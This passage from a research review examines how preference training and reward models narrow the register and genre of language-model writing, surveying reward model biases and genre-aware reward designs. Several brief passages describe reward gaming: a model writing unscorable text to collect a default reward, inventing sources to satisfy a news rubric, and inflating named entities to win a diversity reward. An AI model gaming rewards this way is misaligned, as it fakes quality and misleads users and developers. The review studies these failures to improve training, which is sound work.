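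The researchers measured how typical an answer is by the average log-probability per token that a base model gives it. From HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, they formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical. With GLM 4.5, the difference was 19 points.

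*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a simpler check on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–56% of human comparisons of summaries and in 56–62% of pairs from the other three datasets. UltraFeedback, one of those three, contains GPT-4's preferences, so it isn't direct evidence of human taste.

The main weakness is that typical text is often better in other ways. A rambling or garbled answer is improbable, and raters would mark it down for good reason even if its facts were right. Matching answers on correctness doesn't remove such differences, so typicality itself may account for only part of the 17–19 points.

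Typicality bias should also cause more narrowing within genres than convergence between them. A base model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so a typical response to a request for a letter reads like a letter. Raters with this bias would push models toward the most conventional texts in each genre.

The effect on training is probably smaller than the paper's formula implies. Zhang and colleagues show that a bias of strength α raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where an exponent of 1 means no change. With their estimate of α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would severely concentrate the output. However, they estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives an exponent of about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.3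 at β = 0.01.

#### Predictable stories and model judges

Language models do not clearly prefer predictable text when they judge fiction. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers estimated how much a judge's choice depended on each story's predictability, holding length constant.

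After tuning, the models wrote more predictable stories but hardly changed as judges of stories. Measured by a base model from the other family, the tuned versions' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. When choosing the better of two stories, OLMo-2's base version favored the more predictable one by only 2 or 3 percentage points in an average pair, and Zephyr's base version slightly favored the less predictable one. No judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by even one point after training, though with only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out growth of almost 3 points in an average pair.

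A model can therefore learn to write more predictably without learning to judge predictable stories as better. This is a reason not to assume that a bias found in one kind of text applies to every kind. It doesn't contradict the HelpSteer result, because small models judging flash fiction differ in too many ways from people rating an assistant's answers.

Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared. The wording of the question also affected their choices. When asked which text was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT version chose a version of the story with its words in random order over the intact one 87% of the time. A test of a judge's stylistic preferences should therefore start by checking that the judge can do the task.

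### Lighthouses in the preference data

Another way to look for a preference in training data is to count the names and settings that recur in model stories. Hamilton and Mimno compared how often these words occur in stories by current models, in contemporary novels, and in the stories used to train Olmo 3 after the base stage. The table shows occurrences per million words.

| Word | Model stories | Novels | Olmo 3 training stories |
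|---|---|---|---|
| *Elias* | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| *Elara* | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| *lighthouse* | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

*Elara* hardly ever occurs in novels but is fairly common in the training stories, so earlier models probably wrote many of them. Models trained on these stories may therefore learn an older model's habits as much as anyone's taste. The differences between the stories' sources fit this explanation only loosely. Of the about 59,000 stories derived from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, 2.6% contain at least one of the 11 stock words. The rate is 14% for stories from UltraFeedback and 20% for those from a set of prompts that impose several constraints on the answer.

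Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the cause may be a preference about content, and leave testing this to future work. Many of the other training stories feature copyrighted characters or adult material, which models may learn to avoid, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. If so, lighthouses could appear more often without anyone preferring them, just as training can make pronouns rarer without raters caring about them.

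### Length, formatting and formality

Human votes give some direct evidence about style preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used an AI model to label which of two answers showed more of a trait, such as verbosity, and compared the labels with people's choices. Its strength measure is 0 if the trait has no association with the choices and 1 if people always choose the answer with more of it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had higher strengths than factual correctness (0.11).

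The trait closest to register is formal language. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same answers, its strength was 0.10–0.13 for people and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. If one answer was more formal in every pair, a strength of 0.10 would mean people chose it 55% of the time. These are correlations, so people may have chosen formal answers because they were longer or more thorough. The figures also combine all the prompts, so people could prefer formal answers overall but dislike them for some requests, such as birthday messages.

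#### Sorting existing pairs

Reward models learn from choices like these, and several teams have measured what they learn. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They compared pairs in which the better answer had more of a feature with pairs in which it had less. A reward model that ignores the feature should do about equally well on both, provided that they are equally difficult. The table shows the accuracy of three reward models, first for "more" and then for "less".

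| Feature of the better answer | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90% / 89% | 95% / 78% | 97% / 96% |
| Paragraphs | 93% / 91% | 93% / 76% | 98% / 94% |
| Exclamation marks | 94% / 86% | 91% / 71% | 98% / 91% |
| Bold type | 94% / 100% | 94% / 67% | 98% / 67% |

FsfairX appears to rely heavily on all four features, while the other two show clear gaps mainly for exclamation marks. The results for bold type are nearly useless because the "less" group may contain as few as three pairs, which would explain why every score in it is either 67% or 100%.

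Sorting pairs this way doesn't fully isolate style. For example, the best reply to a dangerous request may be a short refusal, so the pairs in which the better answer is shorter may involve different tasks from the other pairs. That difference could account for some of FsfairX's 17-point gap for length.

#### Rewriting the same answer

RM-Bench, a test from 2025, avoids much of this problem by having a language model rewrite each answer. Each correct and incorrect answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report results for a reward model they trained from Gemma 2 9B. It chose the correct answer 71% of the time when both answers had the same style, 88% when the correct answer was more elaborate, and 42% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

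Style therefore moved accuracy by 45 points, enough that the reward model scored the wrong answer above the right one more often than not. The preference in the underlying data is much milder. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across public preference datasets.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used human votes to build a test called Arena-StyleConflict, made up of pairs in which style favors the answer voters rejected. Five reward models agreed with the vote in only 20% to 51% of pairs. These figures show that style often outweighed whatever the voters had valued. They don't mean that the models are usually wrong, because the test includes only pairs with this conflict.

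#### When the bias runs the other way

Reward models differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy, but several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often.

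All five models penalized expressions of uncertainty. Starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same answer with it. Such a penalty could affect register if it extends to research articles, where careful hedging is normal.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. They could reduce the biases for length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, but this didn't work well for model-specific style. If a reward model favors one language model's style, training with it could spread that style across genres. However, the experiments used factual and mathematical questions, so they don't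 show whether reward models would favor the same style in a story.

The reversal for length suggests that reward models' preferences don't come only from a universal human taste. Developers' choice of data can change the direction of a preference, so two assistants trained by the same method could drift in different ways.

### Does taste change with genre?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives the most detailed results by genre. It introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test made up of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and non-fiction. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, and removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors.

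Four standard reward models agreed with the annotators only 52.7% of the time on average. Their accuracy varied widely by genre, and RM-Mistral-7B scored 45% on English role-playing but 78% on English scripts. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 82% in English and at least 65% in every genre, although two other models of this type did much worse.

Some of the variation is noise. The paper highlights a range from 18.2% to 81.8%, but both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably represent 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. The English results for two reward models are identical except for one figure, which suggests a copying error.

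Even with larger samples, accuracy by genre wouldn't show whether a reward model's stylistic preference changes with genre. A model that prefers plain writing in every genre would agree with annotators who want plain instructions and disagree with those who want an ornate fairy tale, so its accuracy would vary even though its preference stayed the same. The low average shows that ordinary reward models are poor at recognizing what skilled readers like, but it doesn't show which style the models favor or whether that style is the same in each genre.

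Mao and colleagues' experiment with random prompts comes closer, since most of the difference in reward between two answers remained when neither answer fitted the prompt. But the random prompts changed the topic as well as the genre. RM-Bench has a suitable structure because it crosses styles with tasks, but its tasks are chat, coding, mathematics and safety, and its three styles differ in length and formatting. None of these studies reports how raters' or reward models' preferences for Biber's features vary by genre.

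### A test for an interaction between style and genre

A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap. A researcher could rewrite one text in several registers, keeping the facts the same, and score each version under prompts from different genres. The main question is whether the effect of style on the reward depends on the prompt's genre.

Suppose a reward model scores two accounts of the bridge closure, one chatty and one in newspaper style. One prompt asks for a message to a friend, and the other asks for a news report. The invented rewards below show two possible results.

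| Prompt | Same taste: chatty | Same taste: newspaper | Taste varies: chatty | Taste varies: newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a friend | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| News report | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If the preference is the same for every prompt, the newspaper version leads by 2 points under both prompts, so the interaction is 2 − 2 = 0. If the preference varies by prompt, the newspaper version trails by 2 points under the first prompt and leads by 2 under the second, so the interaction is 2 − (−2) = 4. The higher rewards in the second row aren't meaningful by themselves, because reward models are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one lead from the other also removes any advantage that one version has under both prompts, such as clearer wording.

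Very different versions would make the test too easy. A reward model may give a low score to a research abstract as a message to a friend simply because it isn't what the user asked for. Among answers that do follow the request, the model could still favor the same style for every kind of text. It is more useful to compare versions that are all acceptable, such as news reports with slightly more or fewer nouns.

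The versions also need to cover the same range of styles under each prompt. Suppose a reward model has one target, a Dimension 1 score of −10, for every genre. Given letters that score 10 and 20, it will give the higher reward to the less involved letter. Given abstracts that score −30 and −20, it will give the higher reward to the more involved abstract. A researcher could mistake this fixed target for a preference that depends on genre. To avoid this, the researcher should use the same levels under every prompt, for example −20, −10, 0 and 10, and find the level with the highest reward. Two levels aren't enough, because the peak could lie between them. If the peak moves between letters and news reports, the preference depends on genre; otherwise, the reward model has a single target.

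All rewritten versions should have similar lengths and no Markdown, since both affect reward model scores. One model should write all of them, including the version closest to the original, so that a preference for one model's style doesn't favor some versions over others. A tagger can then confirm that the intended features changed and the others stayed roughly constant. *Neurobiber* (2025) describes a neural tagger for Biber-style features that runs up to 56 times faster than comparable tools, which would make it practical to check thousands of rewrites. The experiment also needs many source texts and several prompts per genre, because one unusual text could otherwise determine the result.

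Human raters could compare the same versions in pairs, with the prompt in view. If their preferred level varied by genre but the reward model's didn't, the reward model would be losing information from the human judgments, and a better one could recover it. If people preferred the same level in every genre, using a separate reward for each genre would produce the same convergence.

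## Reward designs that take genre into account

A developer who wants a model to keep its registers distinct can give the reward model more information, change the preference pairs, or change what training optimizes. Researchers have tried all three, though mostly for other purposes, such as adapting to individual users or making stories less repetitive.

### One draft under two rewards

Suppose a user wants a letter telling a friend about a bridge closure, and the model drafts a chatty version and a formal one. Suppose also that raters have compared chatty and formal versions of many texts. They chose the formal version 90% of the time for reports and abstracts but only 30% of the time for personal letters, which made up a fifth of the data.

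A pooled reward that learns one value for formality has to fit the overall rate, which is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It therefore scores the chatty letter 1.27 points below the formal one, since ln(78/22) = 1.27. A reward that learns a separate value for letters scores the chatty letter 0.85 points above the formal one. The table shows how often the model would write a formal letter after training if the reference model wrote both versions equally often.

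| Reward | Lead of the chatty letter | Formal letters at β = 1 | Formal letters at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −1.27 | 78% | Over 99.99% |
| Separate for letters | +0.85 | 30% | 0.02% |

The separate reward stops letters from turning into reports, but at β = 0.1 it also eliminates nearly all formal letters, which 30% of raters preferred.

### Telling the reward model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the judgement into two steps. The system first works out the context, such as who will read the text, and then compares the answers for that context. They prove that the error in the estimated reward gap between two answers is at most

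Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ′(z)| + Σ |Δ′(z)| × |p(z) − p′(z)|

Here p(z) is the probability of context z given the prompt, Δ(z) is the true reward gap in that context, and p′ and Δ′ are the model's estimates. The first sum is the error from misjudging answers in a known context, and the second is the error from misjudging which context applies.

Suppose that 60% of cover letter requests that don't name the employer are for startups, where a chatty letter scores 2 points higher than a formal one, and 40% are for law firms, where it scores 2 points lower. The chatty letter's true average lead is 0.4. A reward model that scores both cases perfectly but uses a startup share of 30% would calculate a lead of −0.8 and rank the formal letter higher. The whole error of 1.2 comes from the second sum, because the model is wrong only about how common each case is. If the prompt names the employer, that sum should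 be close to zero, and accuracy then depends on whether the reward model uses the information.

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts, each favoring a different answer. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the essay with nutritional facts, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about the pizza industry. The context is either a short criterion for what the answer should contain or a scenario describing the situation. Without context, models chose the right answer about half the time.

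| Model | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B after training on such contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The drop from criteria to scenarios matters for register because people asking for a text usually describe the situation, such as a letter to their landlord, rather than linguistic features, such as few contractions. The results after training are probably optimistic, since the training and test data came from the same generator. On a separate dataset, training raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

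Reward models can also ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues took human-judged pairs from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction that asked for bad examples and said that poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed the instruction would mostly disagree with the original votes. The ordinary Mistral reward model still agreed with them 65% of the time, and the version trained on contexts agreed 52% of the time. Telling a model to pay attention to context may not help. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) found no consistent improvement from an instruction to attend closely to a user's earlier preferences, although the test used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

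#### A benchmark built on register theory

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) come closer to testing whether the style a reward model scores highest depends on the request. They drew on Biber's work to define five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed clearly on these scales, then wrote a request to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, highly formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

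A reward model that ranks the four answers in the same order for every request provides a baseline for this design. It would pick the right answer for exactly one request in four and get half of the pairwise comparisons right.

The best of the 24 reward model setups picked the right answer 49% of the time overall. On writing tasks, one of the strongest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right answer 45% of the time and ranked 68% of pairs correctly. The scores of good reward models therefore depend on the request, but only partly. On the same tasks, the implicit reward of a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked only 56% of pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected if the preferred style never changed with the request. A separate reward model from the same project ranked 62% correctly.

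Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice. Even Skywork's model gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 58% of the time, so a training signal could depend on how a user phrases a request. The benchmark is probably easier than real use, since the four profiles are far apart and each request points to one of them. Zhou and Li did not train an assistant with any of the reward models.

A developer could also supply a user's stylistic preferences explicitly. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), giving six reward models either a user's values or their style preferences raised accuracy by about 12% overall. Language models acting as judges gained more from the values, while classifier-based reward models did better with the style preferences.

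### Separate reward heads and a gate

Another approach is to score several qualities separately and let the prompt determine how much each one counts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with several heads, which are output layers that each score one quality, such as helpfulness or safety. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The final score is

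g₁(x) × r₁ + g₂(x) × r₂ + … + gₖ(x) × rₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the heads' scores and the weights g(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the heads turned out to favor long answers, so ArmoRM applies a penalty for verbosity to each score before weighting it.

A gate of this kind could help with register only if some heads measure register. A single formality head wouldn't be enough, because the weights can't be negative. The gate could give formality a high weight for abstracts and no weight for letters, but it couldn't reward a letter for being informal without a second head that scores informality.

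*DMoERM* (2024) sends each prompt to one of five reward models, one each for text creation, role-play, chitchat, factual questions and subjective questions. The router learns from category labels, and each reward model trains on preference data for its own category. This prevents preferences about chitchat from affecting how reports are scored. However, stories, press releases and abstracts would presumably all count as "text creation", so the model for that category could still reward the same style in all of them.

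The same idea works without an explicit reward model. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) builds a gate into DPO, so the probability that answer A beats answer B becomes a weighted average over several implicit rewards:

Σ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The trained assistant is also a mixture, and the same weights determine how much each part contributes to an answer.

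Fixed genre categories work poorly for requests that fit none of them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that separate reward models are brittle when tasks shift, and proposes a single model that infers the right reward from a few example judgements. To reward the right register in eulogies, a developer could give such a model several comparisons between eulogies instead of training a separate eulogy model.

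### Written criteria for each genre

A developer can also write the criteria down in a list, called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a judge model scores an answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The criteria for news might include naming sources and giving the day and place, while those for a letter to a friend might include addressing the friend directly and sounding like talk.

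*Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended writing. The judge gives each rubric item a whole-number score, and the reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. A text that scores 3 out of 5 on one item and 8 out of 10 on another gets a reward of 11/15, or 0.73. If the scoring fails, the text gets a default reward of 0.4, so a model whose text would otherwise get 0.3 could do better by writing something the judge can't score.

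Rubrics have the advantage that people can read and correct them. But a model may learn to satisfy the listed items rather than write well, which the survey calls overfitting to brittle rubrics. If the news rubric rewards naming sources, a model given only a headline can get a higher reward by inventing them.

Some teams have built reward models for a single genre, mainly fiction. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that existing reward models often favor stories by language models over stories by people. It introduces StoryReward, a reward model trained on human-written stories and human preferences, which generally chose better stories from a set of candidates. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for storytelling that explains why one story is better before giving its judgment. Both models could correct a general reward model's preferences in fiction, but neither paper shows what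 happens when a developer combines reward models for many genres.

*Beyond Correctness* instead recommends training that encourages "genre-invariant preference learning". This is compatible with a genre-aware reward if it means judging every genre equally accurately, but it would encourage genres to converge if it means applying the same preferences to all of them.

### Preference pairs that reward adaptation

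*Answering in the User's Variety* introduced Calibrated Accommodation Pairs in October 2026. They change the preference data instead of the reward model, and are meant to train a model to answer speakers of African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) with some features of their own variety. Although dialect depends on the speaker and register on the situation, the training problem is similar because in both cases how often the model should use a feature depends on the prompt.

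The method starts with a request in two versions, one in Standard English and one in dialect. The model answers the Standard English version. A program then rewrites this reply twice, once with dialect features at close to the user's rate (the matched reply) and once with dialect features in every sentence (the exaggerated reply). The three replies have the same content and form three types of pair.

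| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matched | Standard | 1/2 |
| Dialect | Matched | Exaggerated | 1/4 |
| Standard English | Standard | Exaggerated | 1/4 |

The researchers added 60,000 of these pairs to 120,000 ordinary ones and trained OLMo 2 1B on them with DPO. To check that the model had learned more than a few phrases, they measured dialect features that the pairs did not contain. Their main measure compares the rate of dialect features in replies to dialect requests with the rate in replies to the Standard English versions. It is 0 if the two rates are the same and 1 if they differ as much as the rates in the requests do. They call this "convergence", meaning convergence toward the user, but "adaptation" avoids confusion with genres becoming more alike.

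The table shows changes relative to a control model trained on pairs of standard replies. The last two columns give extra dialect features per 100 words.

| Training data | Gain in adaptation | In replies to Standard English users | When asked to answer in Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types of pair | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Without matched over exaggerated | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
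| Without standard over exaggerated | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Dialect over standard only, with no matching of the rate | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |
| Fine-tuning on the matched replies | −0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Simply preferring dialect produced a similar gain to the full method, but the replies caricatured the dialect. Its Singlish replies had about ten times as many dialect features as the user's request, compared with 0.79 times for the full method, and it also put dialect into replies to Standard English users. Fine-tuning on good examples had no measurable effect, so the comparison between replies seems essential. The study doesn't fully explain why removing the pairs for Standard English requests eliminated the full method's gain, even though preferring dialect alone worked without them.

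The method met only two of the five success criteria set in advance. Replies in African American English used dialect features at just 17% of the user's rate, and the model kept using some dialect when told not to. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.017, just below the required 0.02.

The recipe could be adapted to genre. For a letter, the preferred version would use contractions and pronouns at rates typical of human letters, and the rejected versions would be the model's default letter and one overloaded with slang. For a report, the default would be preferred to the slang version, which would stop the letter style from spreading to other genres.

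#### Which stage made replies uniform

The same study measured adaptation at each training stage in 10 open model lineages. The gap between how models treat prestigious and stigmatized ways of writing shrank at both SFT and DPO, because the models stopped adapting to almost everyone. The researchers had predicted that the gap would widen, mainly because of preference training.

The requests also included formal and informal Standard English, so they tested register directly. OLMo 2 7B's adaptation to informal users fell from 0.413 to 0.039 at SFT and to 0.009 at DPO, while its adaptation to formal users was still 0.141 after DPO. The large drop at SFT may depend on the prompt format, because the base model scored only 0.023 when it saw the request as a transcript instead of in the chat template. The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, and it reduced adaptation to informal users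 in all 10 lineages. Preference training therefore contributed to the loss, even if it wasn't the main cause.

*Answering in the User's Variety* also includes a version of the test for an interaction between style and genre. It compares two replies with the same content, one in Standard English and one in the user's variety. It measures how much DPO raised the probability of the second reply relative to the first, both for a user who writes in that variety and for a user who writes in Standard English. If DPO's implicit reward favored adapting to the user, the increase would be larger for the first user. For informal language, it was smaller in six of the 10 model lineages.

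### Matching a human corpus

Nieth and colleagues suggest training models to minimize the MMD between their texts and human texts from the right register, but have not tested this. They expect the training to produce language that suits its purpose and a range of styles as wide as in human writing.

MMD describes a whole collection, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each text. One can derive such a reward from the formula by asking how the squared MMD changes when the model becomes slightly more likely to write a given text:

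2 × (average similarity to human texts − average similarity to the model's other texts)

Suppose again that there is one feature, the two human texts have standardized counts of −1 and 1, and all the model's texts have a count of 0. Another text with a count of 0 has an average similarity of 0.61 to the human texts and 1 to the model's, so its reward is −0.79. A text with a count of 1 has an average similarity of 0.57 to the human texts and 0.61 to the model's, so its reward is −0.08. The second text earns more because it is much less similar to the model's other texts, although it is also slightly less similar to the human texts. A reward for being close to the human average would have been higher for the first text and kept the model's writing uniform.

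*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a closely related reward. For each context, the reward is higher when the features of the model's text resemble those of a reference text, and lower when they resemble those of the model's other outputs. However, the features come from a neural network rather than a list of grammatical constructions, and the method doesn't use a reference corpus for each register.

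Training on Biber's features would raise two practical problems. The 67 counts don't measure whether a text makes sense, so the MMD term would have to accompany an ordinary quality reward or a KL penalty. The MMD estimates would also be noisy, because a training step may include only a few dozen texts from any one genre, far fewer than the 600 in each of Nieth and colleagues' samples.

The choice of corpus would matter too. A model trained to match BBC reports would learn the BBC's house style, and one trained to match recorded conversation might put false starts into written dialogue. Once MMD is the training target, a low MMD is weaker evidence of natural writing, so researchers could train on some features and test on the rest, as the dialect study did.

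Nieth and colleagues also propose two less ambitious uses of MMD, which avoid most of these problems. One is to calculate it during training to track how far a model moves from human language, and the other is to apply it to the fine-tuning examples before training starts.

### Keeping variety within a genre

The letter example showed that a genre-aware reward can still make every letter alike. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, address this by changing how a developer chooses pairs for DPO. The usual approach is to sample many answers to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

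1. The model writes a pool of answers to the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A threshold, ρ, sets how far each group extends.
3. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary one in the bottom group.

If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any answer that scores at least 7 can become the preferred one. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. The researchers measured how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, by how rare its words were in the pool, or by asking a language model.

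In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people with a first name, a city and a job. On average, 24% of the original model's valid answers for each attribute were unique. This share fell to 9% after DPO with freshly sampled answers, whereas DivPO raised it to 54%.

In a second test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title, and in a third, they wrote one-paragraph stories using these words. The table shows the results for the stories, with quality scored by ArmoRM.

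| Training | Unique words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Variety can increase up to a point with little loss of quality. But in every row, the original Llama wrote the stories, and the trained models supplied only the keywords. The results therefore show that DivPO produces more varied ideas, but they don't show that a model trained this way varies its grammar.

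Chung and colleagues (2025) proposed a related method, deviation-weighted DPO, which gives a pair more weight in training when its preferred answer differs more from the other answers to the same prompt.

Neither method would stop convergence by itself. DivPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether letters differ from reports. If the reward model scores formal writing higher in every genre, the top-scoring letters will be mostly formal, and DivPO will pick the most unusual of those. The most unusual letter in that group might also be one that reads like a press release.

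A diversity reward can also be gamed. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a model for varying genre, tone, style and named entities, such as people and places, across its stories. The entity reward led the model to use more than twice as many different entities as the original model. The paper also tests a version that penalizes departures from the original model's number.

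### Corpus tests of the designs

The dialect study is the only one of these projects that counted grammatical features in texts by a trained model. For each feature, it divided the number of uses by the number of places where the feature could have occurred, which is how corpus linguists measure how often speakers omit *that*. But it didn't cover written genres such as news or fiction.

Zhou and Li took their scales from register research, but they asked language models to write at a certain level of formality and did not count features in the answers. Pitis and colleagues measured how often a reward model chose the right answer, which doesn't show how an assistant trained with that reward model would write. Lanchantin and colleagues counted unique words. No one has yet run the obvious test of these designs, which is to train one model with a pooled reward and another with a genre-aware reward,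 both from the same SFT checkpoint, and compare their dimension scores across several genres.

### What a genre-aware reward would cost

Genre-specific rewards require a genre label for each request. Users could name the genre, but many requests don't include it, and classifiers make mistakes. A wrong label could be worse than none, because a specialized reward would push the text more strongly toward the wrong register. In the invented letter example, a letter labeled as a report would lose 2.2 points for being chatty, compared with 1.27 under the pooled reward.

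Many texts also mix genres. Suppose a gate splits its weight evenly between a letter reward that peaks at a Dimension 1 score of 20 and a report reward that peaks at −15. If the two peaks have the same shape, the combined reward is highest at 2.5. This target might suit an email to a colleague who is also a friend, but it would be a poor one for a news report that quotes a long conversation, where only the quotes should sound like speech. New genres are harder still because a reward model for posts on a new platform has no examples to learn from.

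Most genres would have little preference data. In the dialect study, adding one-sided pairs had no clear effect when they made up 14% or less of the training pairs, and raised adaptation only at 33%. Not every genre could make up a third of the data. Genres may need less, because base models already write letters and reports quite differently, but nobody has measured how much they need. Training one reward model for all genres, with the context as an input, uses scarce data better than training a separate model for each.

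Genre-based rewards also risk fixing conventions in place. Human registers change, and a reward built from older newspapers would penalize newer ways of reporting. Defining a genre's norms also means choosing whose writing counts as typical. *Answering in the User's Variety* leaves it to the speakers of a dialect to decide whether a model should reply in it. Similarly, writers and readers of a genre may not want a developer to decide how it should sound.

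### Is it enough to ask for the register?

Prompting is far cheaper than retraining, and it can work well when the request is specific. By default, OLMo 2 7B after DPO used features of African American English at 0.9% of their rate in authentic text. When the researchers explicitly asked for the variety, this rose to 57%, which shows that the model kept the ability through training but didn't use it by default.

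Vague requests had much less effect. An instruction to "match my style" raised the model's adaptation to African American English only from 0.001 to 0.003, and its adaptation to British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104. This is a problem for register because most people can't name the features that make a letter sound right. Nieth and colleagues found that adding human examples to the prompt doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

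A sensible first step is to prompt the model with a clear description of the reader and purpose, then measure the result across genres. If a prompt restores the differences between genres, a developer could put it in the system prompt or train the model to behave that way without it. A new reward is worth developing mainly where good prompts fail or where users can't be expected to write them.
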